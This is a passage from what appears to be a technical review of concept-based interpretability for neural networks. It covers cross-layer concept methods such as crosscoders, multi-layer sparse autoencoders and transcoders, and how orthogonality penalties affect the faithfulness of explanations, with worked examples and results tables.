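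In ResNet50, the number of prototypes doubles from each layer to the next. If every prototype has one link to the next layer, at least half of the prototypes in each later layer have no predecessor, which leaves room for new concepts. However, every prototype in the first three layers gets a successor, even if the network stops using its concept.

Moon and Shin tested the method on synthetic shapes and on the AWA2, Caltech-101 and CUB-200 photographs. According to the abstract, it matched or exceeded the baseline's accuracy and raised scores for concept completeness, purity and distinctiveness. They also saw concepts develop smoothly across layers without overlapping, and concluded that the explanation was more faithful. The smoothness is weak evidence of faithfulness, because training rewards it directly. The Visual Concept Connectome avoids this problem because its links come from a network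 that has already been trained. For MCPNet-CLL, one could suppress stripes in layer 2 and check whether the linked prototype in layer 3 responds less.

Links made during training may also fix relations that would otherwise change. In the small ViT that Järve and colleagues studied, features shifted towards earlier layers early in training, by about 2.5 layers on average where the shift was strongest. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any layer and stage of training. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner. MCPNet usually starts from a pretrained network, so much of this movement has probably happened before its losses apply.

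*GCAV* (2025) links a named concept's vectors across the layers of a trained network. It aligns the vectors by contrastive learning, then combines them into one global vector with learned attention weights. TCAV scores based on this vector varied much less between layers than ordinary TCAV scores. This makes the explanation more consistent, but the variation it removes may be real. If the class score depends on stripes in layer 3 but not in layer 4, a single global score hides the change.

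### One vector for every layer

Sharing goes further than linking, because the method learns one dictionary for all layers from the beginning. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Lawson's group introduced a simple version, the multi-layer sparse autoencoder, in a paper on the residual stream, the sequence of activation vectors that the skip connections carry from block to block. In Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, the activation $x_\ell$ from any layer $\ell$ passes through the same encoder and decoder:

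$$h_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x_\ell - b))\bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}h_\ell + b$$

TopK keeps only the largest values, usually 32 in the experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Each layer's activation counts as a separate training example, so a concept can have a different strength in each layer but has the same vector in all of them. The design suits a ViT but not the four layers of ResNet50, whose activation vectors differ in length.

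Lawson and colleagues expected an entry to switch on at some layer and stay active in later layers. They tested this mainly on the Pythia language models. Over 10 million tokens of text, most entries were active at several layers, but for any single token an entry was usually active at only one layer, which differed from token to token.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by the entry's activation. For example, if an entry is active only in layer 3 for one token and only in layer 5 for another, equally strongly, the variance is 0 for each token alone and 1 for the two together. In the Pythia models, an entry's variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over many tokens.

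One explanation is that the vector for a concept changes direction from layer to layer. An entry with a fixed vector then stops matching the concept, and another entry matches it instead. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's activations into the form used by the last layer. With this correction, entries stayed active across somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall findings did not change.

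A concept could also drop out of the top 32 without disappearing. Activation vectors grow longer through the network and are standardised before encoding, so a component that stays at six units shrinks relative to the rest.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder allows the vector to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, present it as preliminary work on language models. The encoder adds up what it reads from every layer and produces one activation $f_i$ for each concept. The decoder has a separate vector for each concept in each layer:

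$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $a^\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert$$

Suppose two concepts persist through five layers and combine into a third concept present in the last three layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need 13 entries to represent all three concepts, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

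The sparsity term does not reward this merging by itself. If stripes have an activation of 6 and a vector of length 1 in each of three layers, the penalty is 18. Three separate entries, each with an activation of 6, would have the same total penalty. Merging does free two dictionary entries to represent something else. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a version that treats the three vectors as one long vector. Its penalty would be $6\sqrt{3}$, or about 10.4, so it does reward merging.

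A crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer language model had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of entries. The researchers took this as evidence of considerable redundancy between layers. When the computing budget was large, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

Most of the crosscoder's concepts were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually. Many had vectors of substantial length in most or all layers. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they drifted considerably, even between layers where the concept remained strong. Skip connections alone would leave a direction unchanged, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the network does more than pass these concepts on.

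This drift helps explain the results for multi-layer autoencoders, which treat a concept as the same across layers only if its direction stays the same. Crosscoders instead match concepts by the inputs on which they are active. However, each concept in a crosscoder has only one activation per input, shared across layers, so a crosscoder cannot show that a concept appears in layer 3 for one photograph and in layer 5 for another. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar design partly for this reason.

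### Does a shared concept depend on several layers?

A crosscoder can also write a concept to many layers while reading it from only one or two. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found this in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of language models. They removed one layer at a time from the input and measured how much each entry's activation $z_i$ changed:

$$S_i^{\ell} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x)}\right|, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

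They call $c_i$ functional coherence. It is 1 if the entry depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. It averaged about 2 for a standard crosscoder. When they calculated the same ratio from the lengths of the decoder vectors, as earlier work had in effect done, it was above 7.

The concept may still be present in the other layers despite the low value. Suppose an entry has an activation of 6. It could read two units from each of three layers, which gives a functional coherence of 3, or all six from one layer, which gives 1. If the layers contain the same information, both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss is the same for both.

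Demou and colleagues made two changes to the crosscoder. Factorisation computes every encoder and decoder weight from three small matrices, one for the channel, one for the concept and one for the layer:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\bigr)$$

All the concepts share the layer matrices, so they can no longer have unrelated weights in every layer. During training, masking sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of the tokens lose at least one layer. An entry that reads from a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

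The table shows the results for Pythia-410M. F1 measures how well individual entries identify the class of a text, averaged over six tasks.

| Method | Functional coherence | Cosine with original activations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | Not applicable | 0.936 | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | About 2 | 0.870 | 47.4 |
| Factorised | About 2 | 0.928 | 74.3 |
| Factorised and masked | About 4 | 0.926 | 68.1 |

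Factorisation produced the whole gain in F1, and masking reversed part of it, so dependence on more layers did not make the entries better at these tasks. However, the masked version's most coherent entries responded to meaningful groups of words, such as US states and cities, while its least coherent ones responded to digits or punctuation. A language model classed 3,319 of its 16,384 entries for Gemma 2-2B as meaningful, compared with 405 for a standard crosscoder. This comparison did not include the version without masking, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Each result also comes from a single training run.

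Masking resembles the layer-wise dropout in MCPNet++, which may encourage a second prototype for the same concept in another layer. In a crosscoder, masking affects how a single entry uses the layers, so the list of entries need not grow. But because training then rewards dependence on several layers, high functional coherence is no longer independent evidence that the network spreads the concept across layers.

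### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

A transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation. In a transformer block, that step is the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through a sparse set of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from earlier layers also contribute to the prediction. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for such models, gives the intuition behind them, which is that features can persist across layers while changing form.

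Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied the method to two versions of CLIP's image encoder. Both have 12 layers. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide. If $x_i$ is the input of the MLP in layer $i$, the transcoder computes

$$z_i = \phi(x_i E_i), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i W^{i \to j}$$

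The function $\phi$ makes $z_i$ sparse. One version keeps only the 128 largest positive values for each token. Layer $j$'s output is a sum of contributions from layers 1 to $j$, so 12 layers require 78 decoders.

The target is what each MLP adds to the activations, so a skip connection can carry a concept such as stripes forward without adding another entry to the explanation. Concepts can still repeat, because each layer has its own encoder and several encoders may learn to detect stripes. Chatzoudis and colleagues did not count these repeats.

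On average, the transcoders reproduced between 85 and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The researchers then replaced the MLPs inside the network, so that errors in one layer affected the layers after it. They measured accuracy by letting CLIP match each image to the most similar class name. The results below are for ViT-B/32 with 128 active features:

| Replacement | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
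|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| Class token, all layers | 61.74% | 43.36% | 80.86% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| All tokens, all layers | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |
| All tokens, all layers, separate transcoders | 53.89% | 39.54% | 70.10% |

The replacement preserves accuracy for the class token and for the last layers, but not for the whole network. The class-token test is also easier than it may seem, because the patch tokens still pass through the original MLPs, and the original attention layers still carry information from the patch tokens to the class token.

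Separate transcoders for each layer did slightly better when they replaced everything, so sharing features across layers did not make the substitute more faithful here. ViT-B/16 was more robust. With another sparsity function, which learns a threshold for each feature, its accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 84.34% to 83.12% after full replacement.

To compare the layers, Chatzoudis and colleagues project each layer's contribution $c_{i\to j} = z_iW^{i\to j}$ onto the complete prediction:

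$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{c_{i\to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}$$

They average this score over tokens and images. If three layers contribute $(3,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the total is $(4,0)$ and their scores are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. The scores always add up to 1, and a negative score means that the layer's contribution opposes the total.

For patch tokens, each layer's own features accounted for most of the prediction. The first layer also contributed noticeably at every depth, which Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest may reflect edges and textures that persist. For the class token, contributions came from many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much to the final MLP output as the last layer did. These contributions are totals for whole layers, so they do not show which concepts persist.

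The researchers tested the scores by changing only the prediction for the last MLP. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 80.54% with all the contributions, 74.94% without the highest-scoring layer and 80.56% with only the four highest-scoring layers. The contrast was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where the corresponding figures were 61.31%, 59.68% and 59.96%. The researchers did not test removing a randomly chosen layer, which would have shown how much of the drop depends on the ranking.

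The contributions also describe the substitute, and not necessarily the original network. A feature in layer 2 may predict the MLP output in layer 9 because both respond to zebras, even if the network computes that output through a series of steps in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such shortcuts probably make the substitute's causal steps differ from the original network's.

### Striped texture in three layers

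Suppose a network represents striped texture in three layers, with a vector that turns slightly from one layer to the next. Its strength in two photographs is:

| Photograph | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Striped shirt | 3 | 5 | 0 |

By layer 4, the network has dropped the stripes on the shirt but kept those on the zebra.

A penalty that forces the layers apart would change these numbers, because it retrains the network. Layer 2 might keep "stripes", while layer 3 learns "zebra coat" and layer 4 learns "animal with a mane". The explanation would then list three distinct concepts, without showing that the original network used the same property three times. Stripes on a shirt may also no longer be available to the later layers.

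A chain also lists three concepts, but links them. It can keep all six strengths and show that the shirt's stripes end after layer 3. However, it gives no single measure of how much stripes matter, because it divides their importance among three entries. If training created the links, as in MCPNet-CLL, the chain also does not show whether the original network had the same connections.

A crosscoder lists one concept with three vectors, one for each layer. Each photograph has a single activation, so the ratio between the layers must be the same for both. Without the sparsity penalty, the closest fit is:

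| Photograph | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Striped shirt | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The list is short, but it wrongly shows the shirt's stripes in layer 4. A larger crosscoder could correct this with a second entry for stripes that end after layer 3, but stripes, originally one concept, would then have two entries.

A multi-layer autoencoder could keep the separate strengths under one entry if the stripe vector hardly turned between layers. If it turned by 30 degrees per layer, an entry aligned with layer 3 would measure about 1.7, 6 and 3.5 for the zebra in layers 2, 3 and 4. If it turned by close to 90 degrees, the entry would barely respond to the stripes in layers 2 and 4, and other entries would have to represent them there.

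## What separation costs in faithfulness

A penalty that separates concepts can reduce faithfulness in two ways. Applying it while training a classifier changes the network, so the explanation may fit the new network but not the one people wanted to understand. Applying it to a method that explains an already trained network leaves the network unchanged but may make the explanation inaccurate.

### Explaining a network that the penalty has changed

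Suppose a nature reserve counts birds with a ResNet50 and wants to know why the network confuses two species. Retraining it as an MCPNet, with the penalty on similar channel segments, gives distinct concepts. However, these concepts describe the retrained network, which is a different classifier and may not make the same mistake, or may make it for another reason.

MCPNet was about 94% accurate on Caltech101 both with and without the penalty, but the two versions could still disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 11.9% of the test set, depending on how many of their errors fell on the same images. Such disagreement does no harm if the reserve replaces the old network with the new one, because the explanation only has to fit the network in use.

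Accuracy is also a poor test for duplicate concepts. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) trained classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, with a loss that pushes the concepts towards right angles to each other. In one test, the researchers added copies of 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the concepts to the list. Neither the concept predictions nor the class predictions became less accurate. The researchers concede that, when concepts partly overlap, several groups of features may contribute to the same concept.

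*Superposition Without Interference?* changes a network to make its concepts easier to edit. The researchers retrained a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2-2B with an orthogonality penalty. They inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through it, and froze its concept vectors. They then fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems.

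To test the edits, the researchers found 12 entries that represented men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. They put each name into each problem. While the model wrote its solution, they switched off that name's entry and switched on one of the other 11, which gave 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in the solution in 62.2% of tests without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The share of correct solutions did not differ significantly.

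Two other measures were less consistent. The middle column below shows how much of the original solution remained after the swap, measured by the longest sequence of words common to both versions. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the entries that were active before and after the swap, so a lower value means fewer side effects.

| Penalty weight | Original solution preserved | Change in active entries |
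|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty was slightly better than none on both measures, but the two weaker penalties were worse than none. The task was also easy, because the name of the person in a word problem does not affect the answer. Replacing a concept that the calculation depends on would be a harder test of isolation.

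Because the researchers adapted Gemma to the autoencoder, their results show that the model can work with nearly orthogonal concept vectors after retraining, but not that its concepts were nearly orthogonal before.

### A right-angled description of vectors 60 degrees apart

A post-hoc method can impose right angles without changing the network. Suppose a layer represents two concepts by vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart:

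$$c_1 = (0.97,\ 0.26), \qquad c_2 = (0.26,\ 0.97)$$

The nearest pair of unit vectors at right angles is $q_1 = (1, 0)$ and $q_2 = (0, 1)$. Each vector has turned by 15 degrees, away from the other.

An image that contains one unit of the first concept and none of the second has the activation $(0.97, 0.26)$. The right-angled pair gives it a reading of 0.97 for the first concept and 0.26 for the second. These readings reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the explanation includes a concept that is absent from the image.

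Edits also go wrong. In terms of the network's own concepts,

$$q_1 = 1.12\,c_1 - 0.30\,c_2$$

Adding one unit of $q_1$ therefore adds slightly too much of the first concept and removes 0.30 units of the second. Deleting the first concept from the image leaves $0.26\,q_2$, which equals $-0.08\,c_1 + 0.29\,c_2$, so the deletion turns part of the first concept into the second.

The error can also change a concept's apparent importance. Suppose a class score rises with the amount of the first concept and depends on nothing else. Moving an activation along $c_2$ does not affect the score, but moving it along $q_2$ lowers it, because $q_2$ contains $-0.30\,c_1$. TCAV uses only the sign of the change, so the second concept would appear to count against the class in every image.

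### Separate vectors for reading and writing

The original vectors also give a false reading if a method takes their dot products with the activation. For the same image, these are 1.00 for the first concept and 0.50 for the second. The right-angled pair reduces the false second reading by almost half, but its vectors are the wrong ones for edits.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) avoids this choice by giving each concept two vectors. The encoding vector describes how the network encodes the concept in an activation, and the decoding vector measures how strongly the concept is present. A decoding vector should have a dot product of 1 with its encoding vector and 0 with everything unrelated to the concept.

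In the example, the decoding vectors are $(1.12, -0.30)$ and $(-0.30, 1.12)$. They give the image readings of exactly 1 and 0, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ can still be used for edits. The decoding vectors are 120 degrees apart, so forcing either pair to a right angle would introduce an error. Doumanoglou and colleagues required orthogonal decoding vectors in an earlier method, but later dropped this requirement to allow more flexible and less redundant groups of activations.

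This also qualifies the theoretical argument in *Superposition Without Interference?*, which derives an upper limit on the side effects of an edit. The limit rises with the average squared cosine between concept vectors, but the derivation assumes that the same vector is used to add a concept and to read it. Under that assumption, adding one unit of the first concept in the example raises the reading of the second by 0.50, whereas the reading does not change if separate decoding vectors are used.

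Separate vectors cannot remove all interference from a large dictionary. Every concept can be read exactly only if there are no more concepts than dimensions, so an autoencoder with a larger dictionary has to rely on only a few concepts being active at once.

The vectors also have to come from data. If $x$ is an activation vector and $z$ is the reading of a concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues start from an estimate of its encoding vector:

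$$\hat{s} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, z]}{\mathrm{var}[z]}$$

This estimate is correct if the rest of the activation varies independently of the concept. Suppose an activation contains $\alpha_1$ units of "boat" and $\alpha_2$ units of "sky", with encoding vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$. Even if $z$ measures the boat perfectly, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{s}_1 = s_1 + \frac{\mathrm{cov}[\alpha_1, \alpha_2]}{\mathrm{var}[\alpha_1]}\,s_2$$

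If boats and sky tend to occur together, the estimated vector for "boat" contains some sky.

### The same angle with a different cause

Two estimated vectors can therefore be 60 degrees apart even when the network represents the concepts at right angles. In the earlier example, the vectors $h$ for white heads and $k$ for yellow beaks are at a right angle. If 63% of white-headed birds have yellow beaks, compared with 37% of other birds, estimating each vector as a difference of averages gives a cosine of 0.5 between them.

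The nearest pair of perpendicular vectors then points exactly along $h$ and $k$, so the correction that misdescribed the network in the previous example makes the explanation accurate here. The two estimated vectors form the same angle in both cases, so they alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to trained vision networks. Its baseline vectors are proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. The paper adds the basic orthogonality penalty, the sum of squared cosines, to the loss that fits these vectors.

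The researchers used the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet18, which have far more channels than there are concepts. They tested 40 labelled attributes of CelebA celebrity portraits and body parts of artificial birds. In the bird images, each type of beak appeared with a particular type of tail 70% of the time.

AUROC measured how well each vector still represented its concept. It is the probability that an image with the concept has a higher reading than one without it, and it equals 0.5 at chance and 1 when the vector separates the images perfectly. After 300 passes over the data, the vectors were almost perfectly orthogonal, and average AUROC was only slightly lower in most experiments.

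With small penalty weights, average AUROC rose slightly above the baseline, and with weights between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors were both orthogonal and accurate. With much larger weights, AUROC fell sharply. In the limit, the penalty would probably produce random orthogonal vectors with no relation to the concepts.

The effect also varied between concepts, which the average does not show. On VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC and "young" lost the most. Erogullari and colleagues describe this as a redistribution, in which some concepts become less recognisable and others become clearer. "Young" may have lost AUROC because a face looks young partly because of other attributes on the list, such as hair and skin. A vector at right angles to the vectors for all those attributes would lose some of the evidence for youth.

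The researchers then used the vectors to edit pictures. They added the "necktie" vector inside a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a picture and generates a new one from the code. In their examples, the baseline vector also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the orthogonal vector mainly added a necktie. They did not count how often this happened.

A second experiment removed a concept that the classifier wrongly relied on. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so the network learned to treat it as evidence of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. If the network represents the timestamp and the box by separate vectors, the baseline vector for the timestamp also contains 0.4 times the vector for the box.

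Subtracting the baseline vector made the classifier slightly more accurate on portraits that all carried a timestamp, but clearly less accurate on portraits without artificial marks. With the orthogonal vector, it performed well on both. This is good evidence that the correction can make an edit more precise. But the researchers knew that the timestamp and the box were separate properties because they had inserted both themselves, while nobody can be sure that "young" and "grey hair" are separate.

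### Duplicates that hide importance

Keeping duplicates can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose two channel segments detect a white head, and a class score depends on the larger of their activations:

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$$

For a photograph in which both activations are 6, the score changes as follows:

| Deleted | Score | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | – |
| First copy | 6 | 0 |
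| Second copy | 6 | 0 |
| Both copies | 0 | 6 |

An explanation that deletes one concept at a time would rank both copies as irrelevant, even though the score depends entirely on the white head. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that interventions on single parts of a network systematically miss causes when several similar ones act at once.

Deleting concepts in combination reveals the effect of duplicated concepts. Deleting the first copy has an effect of 0 and deleting the second has an effect of 6, so averaging over both orders assigns 3 to each. Varying the amounts of all concepts at random, as CRAFT does, also helps, because one copy will sometimes be low when the other changes.

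An orthogonality penalty on the explanation would not solve the problem, because the copies occupy separate channels and are already at right angles. A similarity penalty during training might leave only one copy, and deleting it would lower the score by 6. The explanation would be clearer, but the retrained network would have no backup detector, so if noise suppressed the remaining one, the white head would no longer contribute to the score.

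### Matching the activations and matching the predictions

The examples so far assume that the explanation reconstructs the activations perfectly. In practice, there is always some error, and a small error may affect the prediction more than a large one. Suppose an activation is $(5, 0.2)$ and the score difference between two classes is ten times the second value. The network gives the favoured class a probability of 88%. An explanation that keeps only the first value loses less than 0.2% of the activation's squared length, but the probability falls to 50%.

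Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address this by adding a second term to the factorisation used by CRAFT and ICE:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^{\mathsf T})\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations into class predictions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the original and reconstructed activations give the same class probabilities, and it increases as the probabilities become more different.

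The researchers compared the methods on images that the networks had classified correctly, using 25 concepts per class. When they passed CRAFT's reconstructions to the rest of a ResNet-34, the network still classified only 40% of the images in the class "train" correctly. FACE's reconstructions preserved the correct classification for every image in the classes the researchers showed.

The next table gives the broader results for ResNet-34. The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed one by one, and a higher value means a faster fall.

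| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
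| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

ICE had the best reconstruction of the activations and the lowest deletion score on all three datasets, so a low reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much the listed concepts matter to the prediction. FACE had the lowest KL divergence on all three, which is less surprising because its training minimises KL divergence.

Bhusal and colleagues also use the KL divergence to limit how far the predictions can differ. This limit is rather loose on ImageNet, where a value of 0.220 allows about 33% of the probability to move between classes, on average. On CelebA, a value of 0.021 allows about 10%.

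A high deletion score does not show that a method's concepts are separate. A method that merged all the evidence for a class into one vector would score very well, because deleting that vector would destroy the prediction immediately. Importance was more concentrated in a few concepts with FACE than with the other methods, which may partly explain FACE's higher score.

The right-angled pair in the earlier example would also pass FACE's test. It reconstructs the activation exactly, so every later layer produces the same output and the KL divergence is 0. In two dimensions, the same is true of any two vectors that aren't parallel, including a random pair.

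Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) make the same point for complete classifiers in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A post-hoc concept bottleneck computes concept values from a trained network's activations and predicts the class from those values alone. They prove that if the activations lie in a flat space with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random vectors are enough to recover them, so a classifier can reproduce the original predictions from "concepts" that mean nothing. Their experiments confirmed that random vectors can reach competitive accuracy.

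### Overlap that may belong to the network

Whether separating concepts misdescribes a vision network depends on how the network arranges them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this arrangement in DINOv2, using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 entries. Each image patch could activate about eight entries, and the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations.

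Fel and colleagues compared the angles between the concept vectors with those in a random dictionary and in one that was as close to orthogonal as possible. The vectors were random at the start of training and became less orthogonal as it went on. Most pairs overlapped weakly, but a noticeable minority formed tight clusters. The researchers call this structured redundancy and suggest that it may help the network specialise or reuse concepts in new combinations.

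Some clusters had a recognisable purpose. The 100 concepts that mattered most for dividing an image into objects were more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts were, and the top 50 all responded along the edges of objects, such as the ears of animals, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins. A penalty that pushed their vectors apart could hide that the network represents them as related.

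Other pairs, such as white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. The basic orthogonality penalty would push these opposites towards right angles, as it would copies, but the C²R penalty would not.

Some related concepts in the network also shared no pixels. For classes such as "rabbit", one of the three most important concepts was active everywhere except on the rabbit, but only when a rabbit was present. The concepts for the rabbit and its surroundings may therefore both indicate the class, but listing them separately is still useful because they cover different parts of the image.

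It is unclear how much of this structure comes from DINOv2 and how much from the autoencoder. Fel and colleagues note that activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a dictionary trained to reconstruct them will have more vectors in the directions with more variation. They also required every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. If all activations share a common component, this rule alone would make the vectors more similar.

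Research on language data suggests a reason why a network might benefit from overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. In the main experiments, the lists covered 10,000 words. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its vector, the autoencoder reconstructs word $i$ as

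$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

The sum includes interference from other words. If the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas". Since the words often appear together, this interference usually improves the result.

Overlap also lets the autoencoder use smaller weights. If it used overlap alone to compress 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers, the squared weights would add up to about 1,000. If it gave each word a vector of length 1 and filtered out the interference, they would add up to about 10,000. Related words formed clusters when compression was strong. The clusters weakened when the autoencoder had more numbers to work with, and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

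A vision network trained with weight decay might place wheels and roads closer together for the same reason. An explanation whose vectors are at right angles would then omit a relation the network relies on. However, in DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28, or 8% of the variation) between how often two concepts were active together and how similar their vectors were. This may underestimate the effect, because an autoencoder that allows only a few active entries tends not to activate two similar ones together.

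Fel and colleagues also propose that DINOv2 represents a patch as a sum of mixtures, for example of animals, colours and textures. The weights within each mixture add up to 1, so a higher weight on "rabbit" leaves less for "fox" and "cat". If the weights of three animals vary equally, the average correlation between pairs must be −0.5, and a decorrelation penalty could not reach zero unless the weights stopped adding up to 1. The researchers present their evidence for this as preliminary, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

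### Easier to edit, but not necessarily easier to read

The best evidence that separation helps comes from editing experiments. Neckties, timestamps and first names were easier to change without affecting other concepts when the concepts' vectors were closer to perpendicular. But in each experiment, the researchers chose properties that can vary independently. A person can wear a necktie without having a moustache, and the name in a word problem can change without affecting the sum. Nobody has shown the same benefit for concepts that depend on each other, such as a bird and its beak.

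The evidence that separated concepts are easier to read is much weaker. Bhusal and colleagues did not test their concepts on people, and they note that their additional loss might affect readability. In the experiments on C²R, a language model could predict an entry's activity from its description as well with the penalty as without it. A shorter list may still save the reader time, but these studies did not measure that.

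Clean explanations can also hide relationships the network has learned between concepts. Erogullari and colleagues produced heatmaps for the concepts "blond hair" and "necktie" in a network trained to recognise blond hair. With the baseline vectors, each concept's heatmap showed negative values in the region of the other. The researchers suggest that the model tends to treat one as evidence against the other. Making the vectors orthogonal removed most of these negative values, although the network itself had not changed.

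The heatmaps explain the concept vector's output, not the class score, so they do not prove that neckties lower the classifier's score for blond hair, though they suggest that they might. Someone checking the classifier for bias would want to see this relation, while someone adding a necktie to a portrait would want to remove it.

Real relations between concepts can also make a model more accurate. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) used images with numbers and colours, and increased how often the two agreed from 0 to 100%. As agreement rose, the models predicted both the concepts and the classes more accurately. User corrections also became more effective, because a model that has learned the relation can predict the number from the colour. But a model that relies on the relation will make mistakes when numbers and colours no longer match.

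### Tests that a penalty should pass

Training with a penalty produces a new network, so researchers need to compare its predictions with the old network's image by image, including the mistakes. If the aim is to explain the old network, suppressing an important concept should also have similar effects in both networks. High agreement on predictions is not enough, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways.

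For a post-hoc penalty, the reconstructed activations should preserve both the most likely class and the class probabilities. The same number of random vectors should serve as a control. If they preserve them equally well, the result is not evidence that the chosen concepts are meaningful.

Images that contain only one of two related properties provide a stricter test. Computer-generated birds are convenient for this because a researcher can change the beak and keep the tail, in which case only the beak reading should change. The right-angled pair fails this test because it gives a reading of 0.26 for an absent concept. Researchers can also use these images to check whether a 60-degree angle comes from the network or from the original examples.

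The example images also have to resemble the images the classifier will be used on. To check this, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a second, simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it succeeds easily, concept vectors learned from one set may be wrong for the other. Automatic labels need a separate check for consistent errors, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together. A penalty could force the vectors for those two concepts apart, but it could not recover the distinction missing from the labels.

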